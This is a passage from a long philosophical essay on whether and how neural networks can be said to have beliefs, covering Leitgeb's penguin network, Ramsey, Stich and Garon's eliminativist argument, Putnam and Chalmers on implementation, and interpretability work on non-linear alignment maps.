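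An earlier paper by Kisby and colleagues gave sound axioms for a single Hebbian update but left completeness open. The 2024 paper proves completeness for the repeated update, provided that a complete set of axioms can be found for T and K together. Leitgeb supplied one for T alone, but it is unclear how the two operators interact. Schultz Kisby and colleagues checked the proofs of the main theorem and the most important lemmas in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. This ensures that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, so the remaining question is how restrictive the assumptions are.

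Some of the theorem's assumptions are severe. It requires on/off units, no cycles, and a connection from every unit to every unit in all later layers, although the weight may be zero. Ordinary "fully connected" networks only link each layer to the next. The proof needs the extra connections so that a single shared unit can activate the rest of the learned pattern directly. The weights also grow without limit as the repetitions continue. The theorem doesn't cover versions of Hebb's rule that prevent this growth, or backpropagation, the method used to train most current networks.

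The analysis also keeps the pattern for each simple sentence fixed while the network learns. The pattern for "penguin" is the same before and after the network trains on puffins, and only its consequences change. If training also changed how the network represented penguins, each stage would need a new mapping.

Schultz Kisby and colleagues map φ ∧ ψ to the intersection of the sets for φ and ψ, and ¬φ to the complement of the set for φ. They count a formula as true in the network if its set contains every unit. Leitgeb's rule for "and" uses the union instead, but the two rules are compatible if their set for φ contains the possibilities in which φ is true and Leitgeb's contains those in which it is false, because the complement of an intersection is the union of the complements.

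But the paper also says that the network classifies φ as ψ if the input φ activates the whole set for ψ, which does not work with intersections. A contradiction gets the empty set, which is a subset of every state, so every network would infer a contradiction from every input. The formal definition of the conditional avoids this by, in effect, using the complements of these sets as inputs and conclusions. But learning φ activates the set for φ itself, so learning and inference start from opposite patterns. The printed reduction axiom for T also lacks two negation signs that the theorem requires, and the paper's explanation of what a Hebbian learner comes to find plausible relies on the axiom as printed.

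The puffin example only makes sense if learning about puffins and drawing conclusions about them start from the same pattern. The example is therefore best read with Leitgeb's union rule, on which a more specific description activates more units. This does not affect the main theorem, which is about sets of units and applies whichever formulas one assigns to them.

Under one attractive axiom, ¬ψ holds after learning exactly where ψ doesn't. The mapping guarantees this because it defines the set for ¬ψ from the set for ψ. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* shows that large language models have no such guarantee, since a small update that teaches a model that a statement is true can leave the model's answers about the statement's negation unchanged.

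### Graded activations

Most trained networks have units that can be active to different degrees. A state is then a fuzzy set, to which each unit belongs to some degree between 0 and 1, and the natural counterpart is a fuzzy logic, in which sentences are true to some degree. Schultz Kisby and colleagues leave this extension of their work open. They mention soundness results for how activity spreads in such networks, by Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2021) and by the same two with Gliozzi (2022), but no completeness results.

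With degrees, the rule for "and" is no longer obvious. d'Avila Garcez and Odense list three common ways to combine degrees *x* and *y*: the smaller of the two, the product *xy*, and *x* + *y* − 1 (or 0 if that is negative). Suppose a network counts as believing a sentence if its degree is at least 0.9, and two sentences each have degree exactly 0.9. Their conjunction has degree 0.9 on the first rule, 0.81 on the second and 0.8 on the third, so the network believes it only on the first. Whether the network's beliefs are closed under "and", as beliefs are in Leitgeb's account, therefore depends on the rule.

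We must also decide what the degrees measure. An activity of 0.6 in a unit for "it is hot" could be a vague description of the weather (it is fairly hot) or an uncertain belief about it (there is a 60% chance that it is hot). d'Avila Garcez and Odense call these the fuzzy and probabilistic interpretations.

*Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) uses a many-valued logic, in which truth is graded, to write the training of a network as a sequence of inferences, and proves a weak completeness theorem for that logic. In the worked example, a small network with a target output of 0.8 trains until its error is within 0.1. The formulas describe the training calculation, including how the values in one layer combine to produce those in the next, so they don't ascribe to the network any beliefs about things outside it.

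## Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network: no separate state for each belief

Every mapping so far ascribes beliefs to a network one formula at a time. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that nothing in some networks corresponds to such separate beliefs. They concluded that if the human mind is such a network, people have no beliefs. They illustrated the argument with two small networks that they trained to judge sentences about dogs, cats and fish.

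### Networks A and B

Network A is a feedforward network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It receives each sentence as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate. For example, "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. An output close to 1 means "true" and one close to 0 means "false". Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins". They stopped when every true sentence gave an output above 0.9 and every false one an output below 0.1.

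The network needs its hidden units for this. If the input units fed straight into the output unit, that unit's total input would be one amount for the subject plus another for the predicate. Dogs have fleas and fish don't, so the amount for dogs would have to be larger than the amount for fish. But fish have scales and dogs don't, so it would also have to be smaller.

Network A also gave the right answers to some sentences it had never seen. It accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales".

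The network's judgements depend on 68 weights and five biases (a bias is a constant added to a unit's total input). Most of them contribute to many judgements. For example, the codes for dogs, cats and fish all activate the first two input units, so the weights from those two units affect every judgement.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way as Network A, on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". They report that the differences between the two networks' weights are "many and widespread", and that no particular part of Network B holds the added sentence. They contrast this with the semantic network, an older type of model that has a labelled node for each proposition in memory, so that one can delete a proposition by removing its node without changing the rest.

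The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two networks would probably have differed throughout even without the extra sentence, unless both training runs began from the same weights.

"Fish have eggs" is also easy to add by hand. Its code turns on input units 9 and 10, which are off for all sixteen original sentences. Suppose someone gives unit 9 in Network A the same four outgoing weights as unit 14, and sets unit 10's four outgoing weights to zero. The network will then treat "Fish have eggs" exactly as it treats "Fish have fins", which it judges true, and none of the original sixteen answers will change. The new sentence still isn't stored separately, because the judgement also depends on weights that all sentences about fish share. The edit will also make the network judge "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs" false. The same method wouldn't work for a sentence like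 "Cats have legs", because other sentences use all of its input units.

### Propositional modularity

Folk psychology, or common-sense psychology, is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory, and they think it includes the thesis that beliefs are separate states that have meanings and can each act as a cause on their own. They call this thesis propositional modularity.

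Their example of separateness is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Meaning matters because we use people's beliefs to predict what they will do. People who see a dog nearby, for example, typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.

The example for causation is Inspector Clouseau. A butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could use either belief to infer that the butler is lying. We normally assume that there is a fact about which one he used. He may have used only his belief about the train and not thought about the hotel, although he has long known that it is closed.

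Nothing similar seems to be true of Network A. When it classifies "dogs have fur" as true, many weights, biases and hidden units contribute, and the same ones hold information about cats and fish. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of some other sentence contributed.

Their second argument concerns scientific kinds. Indefinitely many networks, including Networks A and B, would classify "Dogs have fur" as true. If these networks share nothing else that can be described in terms of units and weights, a science of such networks has no use for the category "believes that dogs have fur". Common-sense psychology, by contrast, treats the people who believe this as a natural group about which one can state laws.

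A theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would be more like caloric, a nonexistent fluid that people once thought heat consisted of, because nothing in these networks is similar enough to a belief to count as one. They admit that this is a judgement call.

Their conclusion also requires that the best models of human memory store information in this distributed way, have hidden units with no clear individual meanings, and describe thinking itself, not just the hardware that carries it out. They don't argue that the mind is like this, and they point out that someone certain that beliefs exist can use the same argument against such models.

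### Hidden-unit patterns and dispositions

Critics suggested several ways Network A might store beliefs separately. It might use an undiscovered code, just as a word processor can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still let someone erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues grant that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but see no reason to expect one.

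A more definite proposal is that a belief is the pattern of activation over the four hidden units. For "Dogs have fur", this pattern is (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas the pattern for a sentence exists only while the network is processing it. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. They add that people have a great many beliefs at once, but a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time.

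One network state can contain many of Leitgeb's patterns, so the point about numbers doesn't affect his definition. The point about duration does, which is one reason to restrict active patterns to beliefs about the present situation.

A simpler problem with the proposal is that "Cats have fins" also produces a pattern over the hidden units, though the network classifies that sentence as false. The hidden pattern is therefore at best the network's representation of a sentence it is evaluating, and the belief must also involve the network's true-or-false output.

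Others suggested that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern when it receives the sentence. A network has this disposition whatever its current state, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last long enough, but object that they are not separate causes. When Network A responds to one sentence, there is no obvious sense in which its disposition towards a second sentence either helps or fails to help produce that response.

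This is convincing for Network A, though partly because Network A does so little. It receives a complete sentence and classifies it as true or false, so it never has to recall one fact to infer another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main responses to the argument. One is based on this limitation: feedforward networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory, so they can't show that beliefs would be missing from a network adequate for human thought. The other is that beliefs may be present even in Network A.

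### Representation during training

If hidden-unit patterns do represent something, it is unclear when they start to. Stich (1994) raises this problem in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by the philosopher Andy Clark. Much of what Clark writes suggests that a trained network represents what it recognises by the activity of its hidden units. But this activity changes gradually during training, so Stich asks when the network begins to represent the thing, and whether it represents it better as its accuracy improves. He also asks when, if ever, the network misrepresents something it has learned to recognise. He complains that Clark never explains what "representation" means.

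The 0.9 figure doesn't help for Network A, because it is only a rule for when to stop training. Nothing special happens inside the network as an output passes from 0.89 to 0.91.

Leitgeb's definition can give an exact point at which a network acquires a belief, even though learning is gradual. In the puffin example from the previous section, the first puffin changed the weights, but the network didn't acquire the belief that penguins fly until the second puffin. This belief is false, so the network can misrepresent things. But both answers depend on the assumption that the pattern for "penguin" was about penguins all along, and Stich's question is partly about how a pattern comes to be about anything.

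Ramsey has since become more sceptical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, he argued in 2007 that networks of this sort have no inner representations, let alone beliefs.

There is some evidence on the other side. Nicholas Shea proposes that content belongs to the way hidden-unit patterns cluster, not to single patterns or units. Networks with very different weights could share such clusters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Laakso and Cottrell (2000) trained networks with different structures on the same task, the networks developed strongly similar activation patterns. If that holds widely, networks that agree about dogs may have more in common than Ramsey and colleagues thought, and the argument about scientific kinds is much weaker, though the question about causes remains open.

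### Can a distributed belief act alone?

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, identify an assumption behind the causal argument. Ramsey and colleagues seem to think that if the same units and connections encode several representations, then whenever one of these representations is causally active, they all are. Forster and Saidel offer as a counterexample a small network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is distributed.

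Ramsey replied that no truly distributed feature of their network acts separately. The same complaint could apply to the penguin network, where "penguin" and "has wings" share the unit *n*₁ and are distinguishable only because each also has a unit that the other lacks.

A pattern can have its own effects even if it shares every unit with other patterns. Suppose three formulas have the patterns {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, so that each unit belongs to two patterns. A fourth unit that turns on only when units 1 and 2 are both on will respond to the first pattern and to neither of the others. But if {1, 2} and {2, 3} are active at once, then so is {1, 3}, and the network has a third belief whether or not it follows from the other two. Distributed beliefs can therefore act separately as long as few enough of them are active together.

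Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, thinks that Ramsey and colleagues exaggerate how separate ordinary beliefs are. In his view, a belief explains an action only against a large background of other beliefs, desires and skills, and its content would change if that background changed enough. He suggests that networks can match this more limited separateness. A representation is operative when the connections that encode it are active in the current processing and passive when they are not, though it is often somewhere in between. So Clouseau's train belief was operative and his hotel belief was passive. This account requires knowing which connections encode which belief, but in Network A almost every connection helps encode almost every belief.

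### Clark's counterfactual test

Clark tried to avoid looking for separate parts altogether. As Stich (1991) describes Clark's proposal in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without the belief. If someone sees a car crash and phones for help, the belief that there has been a crash passes this test, but the belief that cats have fur fails because the person would have phoned anyway. One can apply the test without knowing how the brain stores either belief.

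Stich answers with the Clouseau example again. Suppose Clouseau used his belief about the train and never thought of the hotel. If he had lacked the train belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. By this test, the train belief was not a cause, although in fact it was. Such cases are common because people often have several reasons for the same conclusion.

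A small inhibition net can reproduce this case. A unit for the question "is the butler lying?" excites the train unit directly and excites the hotel unit through an intermediate unit. The train and hotel units both excite the unit for "he is lying". The train unit also blocks the connection from the intermediate unit to the hotel unit.

1. With the question unit held on, the train unit and the intermediate unit turn on at the first update.
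2. At the second update, the train unit turns on the conclusion and keeps the hotel unit off. The network is now stable.

If someone cuts the connection from the question unit to the train unit, the hotel unit turns on at the second update and the conclusion follows at the third. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the train belief, and Clark's test fails. Yet the train belief clearly produced the conclusion in the original network, because the hotel unit was never on. Each belief has its own unit here, so the example doesn't bear on distributed storage. It does show that a lasting belief can act by becoming active, and that a belief that stays inactive can be just a reserve.

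The test is even harder to apply to Network A. We would have to remove the belief that dogs have legs and see how the network would have answered the question about cats, but many different changes to the weights would remove that belief. We could instead retrain the network without "Dogs have legs" and see whether it still accepts "Cats have legs". But that would measure the sentence's influence during training, not whether the belief about dogs affected the network's answer about cats.

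In the book that Stich reviews, Clark goes further and denies that folk psychology is committed to beliefs being straightforward causes. He mostly follows Daniel Dennett, who counts anything as a believer if one can reliably predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Clark adds two requirements to exclude cases such as a robot that runs on an enormous table of responses. A believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving the concept. Stich is fairly sure that his cat can't make such judgements, but his family wouldn't accept that it therefore has no beliefs.

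### Smolensky's regions of weight space

Smolensky's "case for belief" places beliefs in regions of weight space, where each point is one complete setting of a network's weights. For Network A, this space has 73 dimensions, including those for biases. One can define the region for "Dogs have fur" as all the points where the network's output for that sentence is above 0.9. Networks A and B are at different points in this region.

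This gives all networks that believe dogs have fur a common property that we can describe mathematically, however different their weights look. It also explains how a network can gain or lose one belief at a time. A network forgets that dogs have fur if its weights leave the region for that belief but stay inside the regions for its other beliefs.

Identifying each belief with a region doesn't make the beliefs separate causes. A single point lies in the regions for all the true sentences at once, and the network's answer to any sentence depends on the point, not on how many regions contain it. Under this definition, being in the region for "Dogs have fur" also just means being disposed to judge that sentence true, so it can't explain why the network judges it true.

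Stich raises a doubt about the whole dispute, citing the reply he and Warfield wrote to Clark and Smolensky. He questions whether the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think beliefs are. If it does, he says, philosophers should stop announcing what "the folk" think and do some empirical work.

### Egan's minimalism

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, looks at some of that empirical work. By the age of six or seven, children can competently explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, and there is no evidence that they have any view about how the brain or mind stores beliefs. Adults agree widely about who believes what while knowing almost nothing about the mechanism. Egan concludes that folk psychology is committed to beliefs being meaningful inner causes of behaviour, but not to any account of what these causes are made of or how they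 are arranged, a view she calls minimalism.

Under minimalism, evidence can still count against the claim that something has beliefs. For example, if Martians controlled a robot's movements from a distance, the robot might behave just like a person, but its behaviour would not come from beliefs of its own.

Egan also finds a gap in the original argument. Ramsey and colleagues infer that because no separate part of the network represents a given sentence, the representation of that sentence plays no causal role. This follows only if a cause has to be a separate part at the level of units and weights, and other sciences don't require causes to be separate parts at a lower level of description. In genetics, for example, a gene is a cause of sickle-cell anaemia even if the complex chemical structure that makes it up has no separate biochemical role and is of no special interest in biochemistry.

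Similarly, she argues that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something, so nobody's beliefs come and go strictly one at a time. Systems that store sentences in a mental code don't clearly handle lasting beliefs better than networks do. They can't store a sentence for everything a person believes, so their defenders also have to treat many beliefs as dispositions.

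Minimalism still includes the claim that beliefs are inner causes with distinct roles, so something has to make it true that the train belief, and not the hotel belief, led Clouseau to his conclusion. Egan's analogy with genes shows that this needn't be a tidy part of a network, but it doesn't show that a network like Network A contains anything that would make the claim true.

Bogdan describes common-sense psychology as a social practice of using and sharing information about other people. He rejects the assumption, which Egan shares with Ramsey and colleagues, that it is a theory of how the mind works.

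Stich came to doubt the final step, from "common sense is wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". The philosopher William Lycan had argued that people could be wrong about a great deal and still be talking about belief. Ramsey and colleagues objected that, by this standard, phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. A year later, Stich called that objection a mistake. He now thought that when a theory is seriously wrong, there is usually no fact about whether its terms refer to anything, so "there are no beliefs" would be neither true nor false. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, argues that eliminativism, in Stich and in earlier writers such as Quine, was mainly a view about how to revise psychological categories, and only secondarily about what exists.

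### Active patterns and general beliefs

Network A's sentences are generalisations that allow exceptions, since a hairless dog doesn't refute "Dogs have fur". In Leitgeb's terms, they express normic beliefs, which depend on how a network responds to an input, rather than factual beliefs, which are active patterns. The objection affects these two kinds of belief very differently.

When the penguin network settles on the input "penguin", each active unit belongs to the patterns for more than one of the network's beliefs, but one can still check for each pattern separately. One can also ask Clouseau's question, which here is whether the network inferred that the thing has wings because it is a bird or because it is a penguin. The unit *n*₁, which is the pattern for "bird", turned on *n*₃, the other unit in the pattern for "has wings". The extra unit in the pattern for "penguin", *n*₄, had no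 effect on *n*₃, so the belief that the thing is a bird was enough for the inference.

The same question about normic beliefs has no answer. The network needs the connection from *n*₁ to *n*₃ to get from "penguin" to "has wings", and also to "can't fly". When a signal passes along the connection, nothing determines which of the two normic beliefs is active. Learning doesn't keep normic beliefs separate either, as the puffin example showed.

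Egan's reply is the best defence of normic beliefs. Whether a network believes that normal penguins can't fly is a fact about how it responds to an input, which anyone can test, and people who talk about beliefs never claimed to know which connections are responsible. If we accept this defence, we can use normic beliefs to predict what a network will conclude from an input, but we often can't say which of them produced the conclusion.

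## Relabelling the penguin network: what ties a pattern to its content

Leitgeb's penguin network draws sensible conclusions about birds as long as the letter *b* stands for "it is a bird". Suppose that we keep the units, connections and patterns as they are, and let the letters stand for something else:

- *b*: it is a fish
- *f*: it climbs trees
- *w*: it has fur
- *p*: it is a shark

All the formal conditions on the mapping still hold. They concern the sets of units that belong to each formula, the logical relations between formulas and the states in which the network settles, and none of these has changed. But the network now has very different beliefs:

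| Belief | With the old labels | With the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| *b* ⇒ *f* | normal birds can fly | normal fish climb trees |
| *b* ⇒ *w* | normal birds have wings | normal fish have fur |
| *p* ⇒ *w* | normal penguins have wings | normal sharks have fur |
| *p* ⇒ ¬*f* | normal penguins can't fly | normal sharks don't climb trees |
| "if *f* then *b*" (always believed) | whatever can fly is a bird | whatever climbs trees is a fish |

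Only the belief that sharks don't climb trees is true. The mapping is the same in both cases, because it pairs patterns with letters. Only the letters' meanings change, and Leitgeb sets those by writing an English word next to each letter. He says informally that the environment causes perceptual beliefs, and he compares units to detectors of red or large objects, but no formal condition requires *n*₁ ever to respond to a bird.

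### Rocks, walls and counterfactuals

Relabelling resembles an older argument that any physical object runs any program. Hilary Putnam gave a version of it in 1988 for finite automata, abstract machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and someone watches a rock for seven minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences such as gravity keep changing it slightly. If "A" means any state the rock was in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "B" means any state it was in during the others, then the rock went through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of its molecules' movements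 has the same structure as the program.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that a real implementation must also behave correctly in counterfactual cases. Whenever the system is in a state that counts as A, it must move to one that counts as B, however it came to be in A. It must also have the right transitions for states it never actually enters. Putnam's rock meets neither requirement. If a truck had driven past in the third minute, the rock might have gone into a state that counts as neither A nor B.

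Chalmers himself shows that this isn't quite enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. It satisfies the counterfactuals for every automaton that takes no input, because the unused dial settings supply states for whatever the automaton didn't do on this run. Adding inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because an object that also keeps a record of its past inputs implements every automaton that gives the same outputs. For example, if such an object always outputs zero, it implements an automaton that works out whether a number is prime and outputs zero either way.

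To solve this, Chalmers requires states to have several components, each in its own region of the physical system. In a false implementation, every component must then carry information about all the others. With three components, such an implementation triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. We could never encounter a system like that, but Chalmers would like a definition that also excludes imaginary systems of this kind.

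In *Counterfactuals Cannot Count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. Bishop's version is that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program on a given input. He uses it to argue that computation can't explain conscious experience. A single run is not enough to ascribe normic beliefs, since these beliefs are dispositions.

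### How far the closures narrow the choice

Inhibition nets easily meet Chalmers's requirement, because their units are separate parts and a closure is defined by what the network would do from every starting state. Watching a rock for seven minutes therefore couldn't show that it implements the penguin network's inferences.

There are 24 ways to assign Leitgeb's four English phrases to the four patterns, one phrase per pattern. Suppose we somehow know that the network believes that normal birds fly and have wings, and that normal penguins have wings but don't fly. This excludes 22 of the 24 assignments. For instance, if we swap "bird" and "penguin", the input "penguin" leads the network to conclude that the thing can fly.

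The other set of labels that survives, besides Leitgeb's, swaps "bird" and "has wings", so that {*n*₁} is the pattern for "has wings" and {*n*₁, *n*₃} the pattern for "bird". This reading is at least as good as the original. The network now always believes that every bird has wings, which is much closer to the truth than what it always believes under Leitgeb's labels, that whatever has wings is a bird. It also has the normic belief that normal winged things are birds, which is false once insects are counted, but it has that belief under Leitgeb's labels too.

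We could exclude the other 22 only because we started with a list of the network's beliefs, but we were supposed to learn those beliefs from the mapping. Someone who prefers the fish labels can start with a different list and find that the network satisfies it perfectly. Chalmers's requirement can't settle the disagreement, because the two sides agree about every transition, actual or possible.

Chalmers grants that most systems implement more than one automaton and that our purposes may determine which description we use. Shagrir argues that theories like Chalmers's even allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once. Searle expected this kind of reply. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably stop walls from running word processors, but that an observer would still decide whether a physical state counts as a symbol at all. That seems too strong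 for the penguin network, where which units are on and how they are connected are plain facts. His older point, that a program's formal structure doesn't give its symbols meaning, fits the fish example much better.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers can also keep the meanings fixed and look for activity that fits them, as they do when they ask which algorithm a trained network uses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this search can succeed for almost any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

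One task is to say whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm might check whether the left pair matches, then check the right pair, and then compare the two results. To test whether a network has a state for "the left pair matches", researchers run it on two inputs, copy the supposed state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

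The state may be spread over many units, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and then convert back to the original ones. Most researchers use only linear maps, such as rotations, because they assume networks encode information linearly.

Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect alignment map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, under four further assumptions:

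- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some activity would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order.

Roughly speaking, each layer's activity still contains all the information in the input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer and select activity that makes the network produce it.

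This proof shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find them by training. For the matching task, they used a small network that was more than 99% accurate. With rotations, the algorithm that checks both pairs was hard to find in the third layer, which might suggest that the network was no longer using those intermediate results. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. The most complex map was still over 80% accurate on an untrained network with random weights. For a different algorithm, which copies the first item and does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% whichever map they used. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for this algorithm.

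Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". Only the larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. For the largest model, the most complex map was almost perfect from the start of training, although the model began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps. Rotations became more accurate roughly as the model improved.

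A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss information that a network encodes in some other way, while one who allows every map will find any algorithm in any network. An untrained model contains no information about who got the mango, so if a mapping finds the right variable in it, the mapping must be supplying that information. Leitgeb's definition avoids this problem because its patterns are plain sets of units and involve no translation, but it can't recognise a belief that a network encodes less directly.

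### Replies from generalisation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the theorem with Putnam and Searle and accept most of it. They say the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, since each map provides a way to control its output. But a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces are alike by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the two results, we can expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows too. A mapping that fits only the examples used to construct it gives no such prediction.

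One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this. The alignment was poor when the test sentences about giving contained names absent from the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues also call the maps strikingly hard to find, but this is true only of the algorithm that stayed near 50%.

A preference for simple maps doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the step of carrying the one when a language model adds two-digit numbers. Adding 27 and 64 involves a carry and adding 18 and 11 doesn't, so copying the "carry" state from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation produced this change. But removing the two dimensions that the map had picked out only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The map had apparently combined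 two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes sums with and without a carry, and another that shifts the answer by ten. The small drop is strong evidence that the model carries the one in some other way, but not proof, because models can sometimes make up for a missing part. The same method also made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have.

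Generalisation is a good test of whether a network really has the states that a mapping describes. But it doesn't help us choose between bird labels and fish labels, at least while we look only at the network, because both sets give the same predictions about which units will turn on after any pattern. Their predictions differ when someone shows the network a robin.

### Correlation with the environment

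If a detector turns *n*₁ on for robins and sparrows but not for trout, {*n*₁} seems to have something to do with birds. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling made this idea precise in the 1980s with situated automata, a theory they developed for designing robots. In their theory, a machine's state carries the content φ if and only if φ holds in the world whenever the machine is in that state. The robot doesn't need to store sentences, because the content of its states depends on how it is connected to its surroundings. This definition rules out the fish labels for any network situated among birds, but it would make them correct for a copy of the network in an aquarium with the right detectors.

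The definition doesn't allow false beliefs. If a wooden decoy turns *n*₁ on even once, then *n*₁ has always carried "there is a bird or a decoy", which is true, rather than "there is a bird". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It matters less when describing what a machine knows, as Rosenschein and Kaelbling did, since nobody can know something false.

Suppose that an ostrich turns on *n*₁ but not *n*₄ in the penguin network. The network settles in the state {*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃}, as it would for a sparrow. Since ostriches can't fly, this state doesn't carry "it can fly". At most it carries "it is a bird and not a penguin", which was already clear from the input. Any network that draws conclusions that its input doesn't guarantee will sometimes be in the same state when the conclusion is false. On this definition, the state therefore never had the conclusion as content, and nonmonotonic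 inference would no longer lead to any new beliefs.

We could relax the definition to require only that φ hold at least 95% of the time. Ostriches would then be harmless exceptions, but the relaxed definition conflicts with the union rule for "and". If "it can fly" and "it has feathers" each hold 95% of the time, both together may hold only 90%, in which case the network would believe each without believing their conjunction.

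Fred Dretske, who built a theory of content on information in 1981, also required perfect correlation, but only during a period of learning. If only birds are around while *n*₁ is being connected to its detector, *n*₁ comes to mean "bird", and a decoy that turns it on later causes a false belief. Jerry Fodor objected that a decoy would also have turned the unit on during the learning period, if there had been one. The unit was therefore responding to "bird or decoy" all along, and it was only luck that no decoys were there.

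Leitgeb's distinction between perceptual and inferential beliefs suggests a partial solution. The input can reach any unit, so a flight detector could turn on *n*₂ directly. If the occasions when the detector does this determine what *n*₂ means, the network can be wrong about the ostrich, because *n*₁ turns *n*₂ on while the flight detector is off. This works best if the pattern for "flies" is {*n*₂} alone, since a bat would set off the flight detector but not the bird detector. The decoy is still a problem because the mistake there is in the perception itself.

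### Functions from selection and training

A decoy that turns on *n*₁ causes a mistake if the unit's function is to indicate birds. Things can fail to perform their functions, which is why many philosophers try to explain content by function. In his later work, Dretske said that a state acquires the function of indicating something when learning makes it a cause of behaviour because it indicates that thing. Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use the state. On her account, the content is the condition that must hold for those systems to perform their function in the way that explains why evolution or learning kept them.

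Millikan's example is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail to warn other beavers. The slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving for cover benefits the other beavers only when there is danger. The theory therefore allows beliefs to be false, even most beliefs of a given kind.

For artificial networks, training can take the place of evolution. Suppose engineers train an output unit to turn on for photographs that people have labelled "bird", and some of those people mistook bats for birds. When the trained unit turns on for a bat, it makes a mistake if its function is to indicate birds, but works correctly if its function is to indicate what people label as birds. Training rewarded both functions equally. Frogs raise the same question, since a frog will snap at any small dark moving thing, and it's unclear whether the state that triggers the snap represents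 flies, food or small dark moving things. Millikan would say food, because that is what the frog's digestion needs. One could similarly ask what people use the output unit for. A conservation group that counts birds with it would have a good reason to call its response to the bat a mistake.

Leitgeb drew the penguin network, and neither evolution nor training produced it, so any functions its units have come from his intentions. If someone trained an identical network to recognise fish, it would have beliefs about fish while in the same states. On this view, one can't determine a network's beliefs from its present structure and surroundings alone. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact duplicate of him. On Millikan's theory, this Swampman would have no beliefs, at least at first, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

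Geiger and colleagues combine several of these ideas. On their account, a state represents a property in a task if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, and the states in between get theirs from their causal role. In the penguin network, their account would work for only half of the units. We can treat *n*₁ and *n*₄ as detectors of birds and penguins, but *n*₂ and *n*₃ don't affect anything else, so the network doesn't use the information they carry.

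We also have to make a choice before we can attribute an error to the network. Suppose a network usually compares pairs correctly but treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with this exception built in describes the network perfectly, and by that standard the network has made no mistake. To say that it misrepresented the pair, we must prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, although it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may predict more, or that a larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and correct it. The choice is much like the one between "bird" and "bird or decoy".

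### The best overall interpretation

David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), asked which whole system of beliefs and desires makes the best sense of a subject's behaviour and of the evidence the subject has had, rather than looking for the content of one state at a time.

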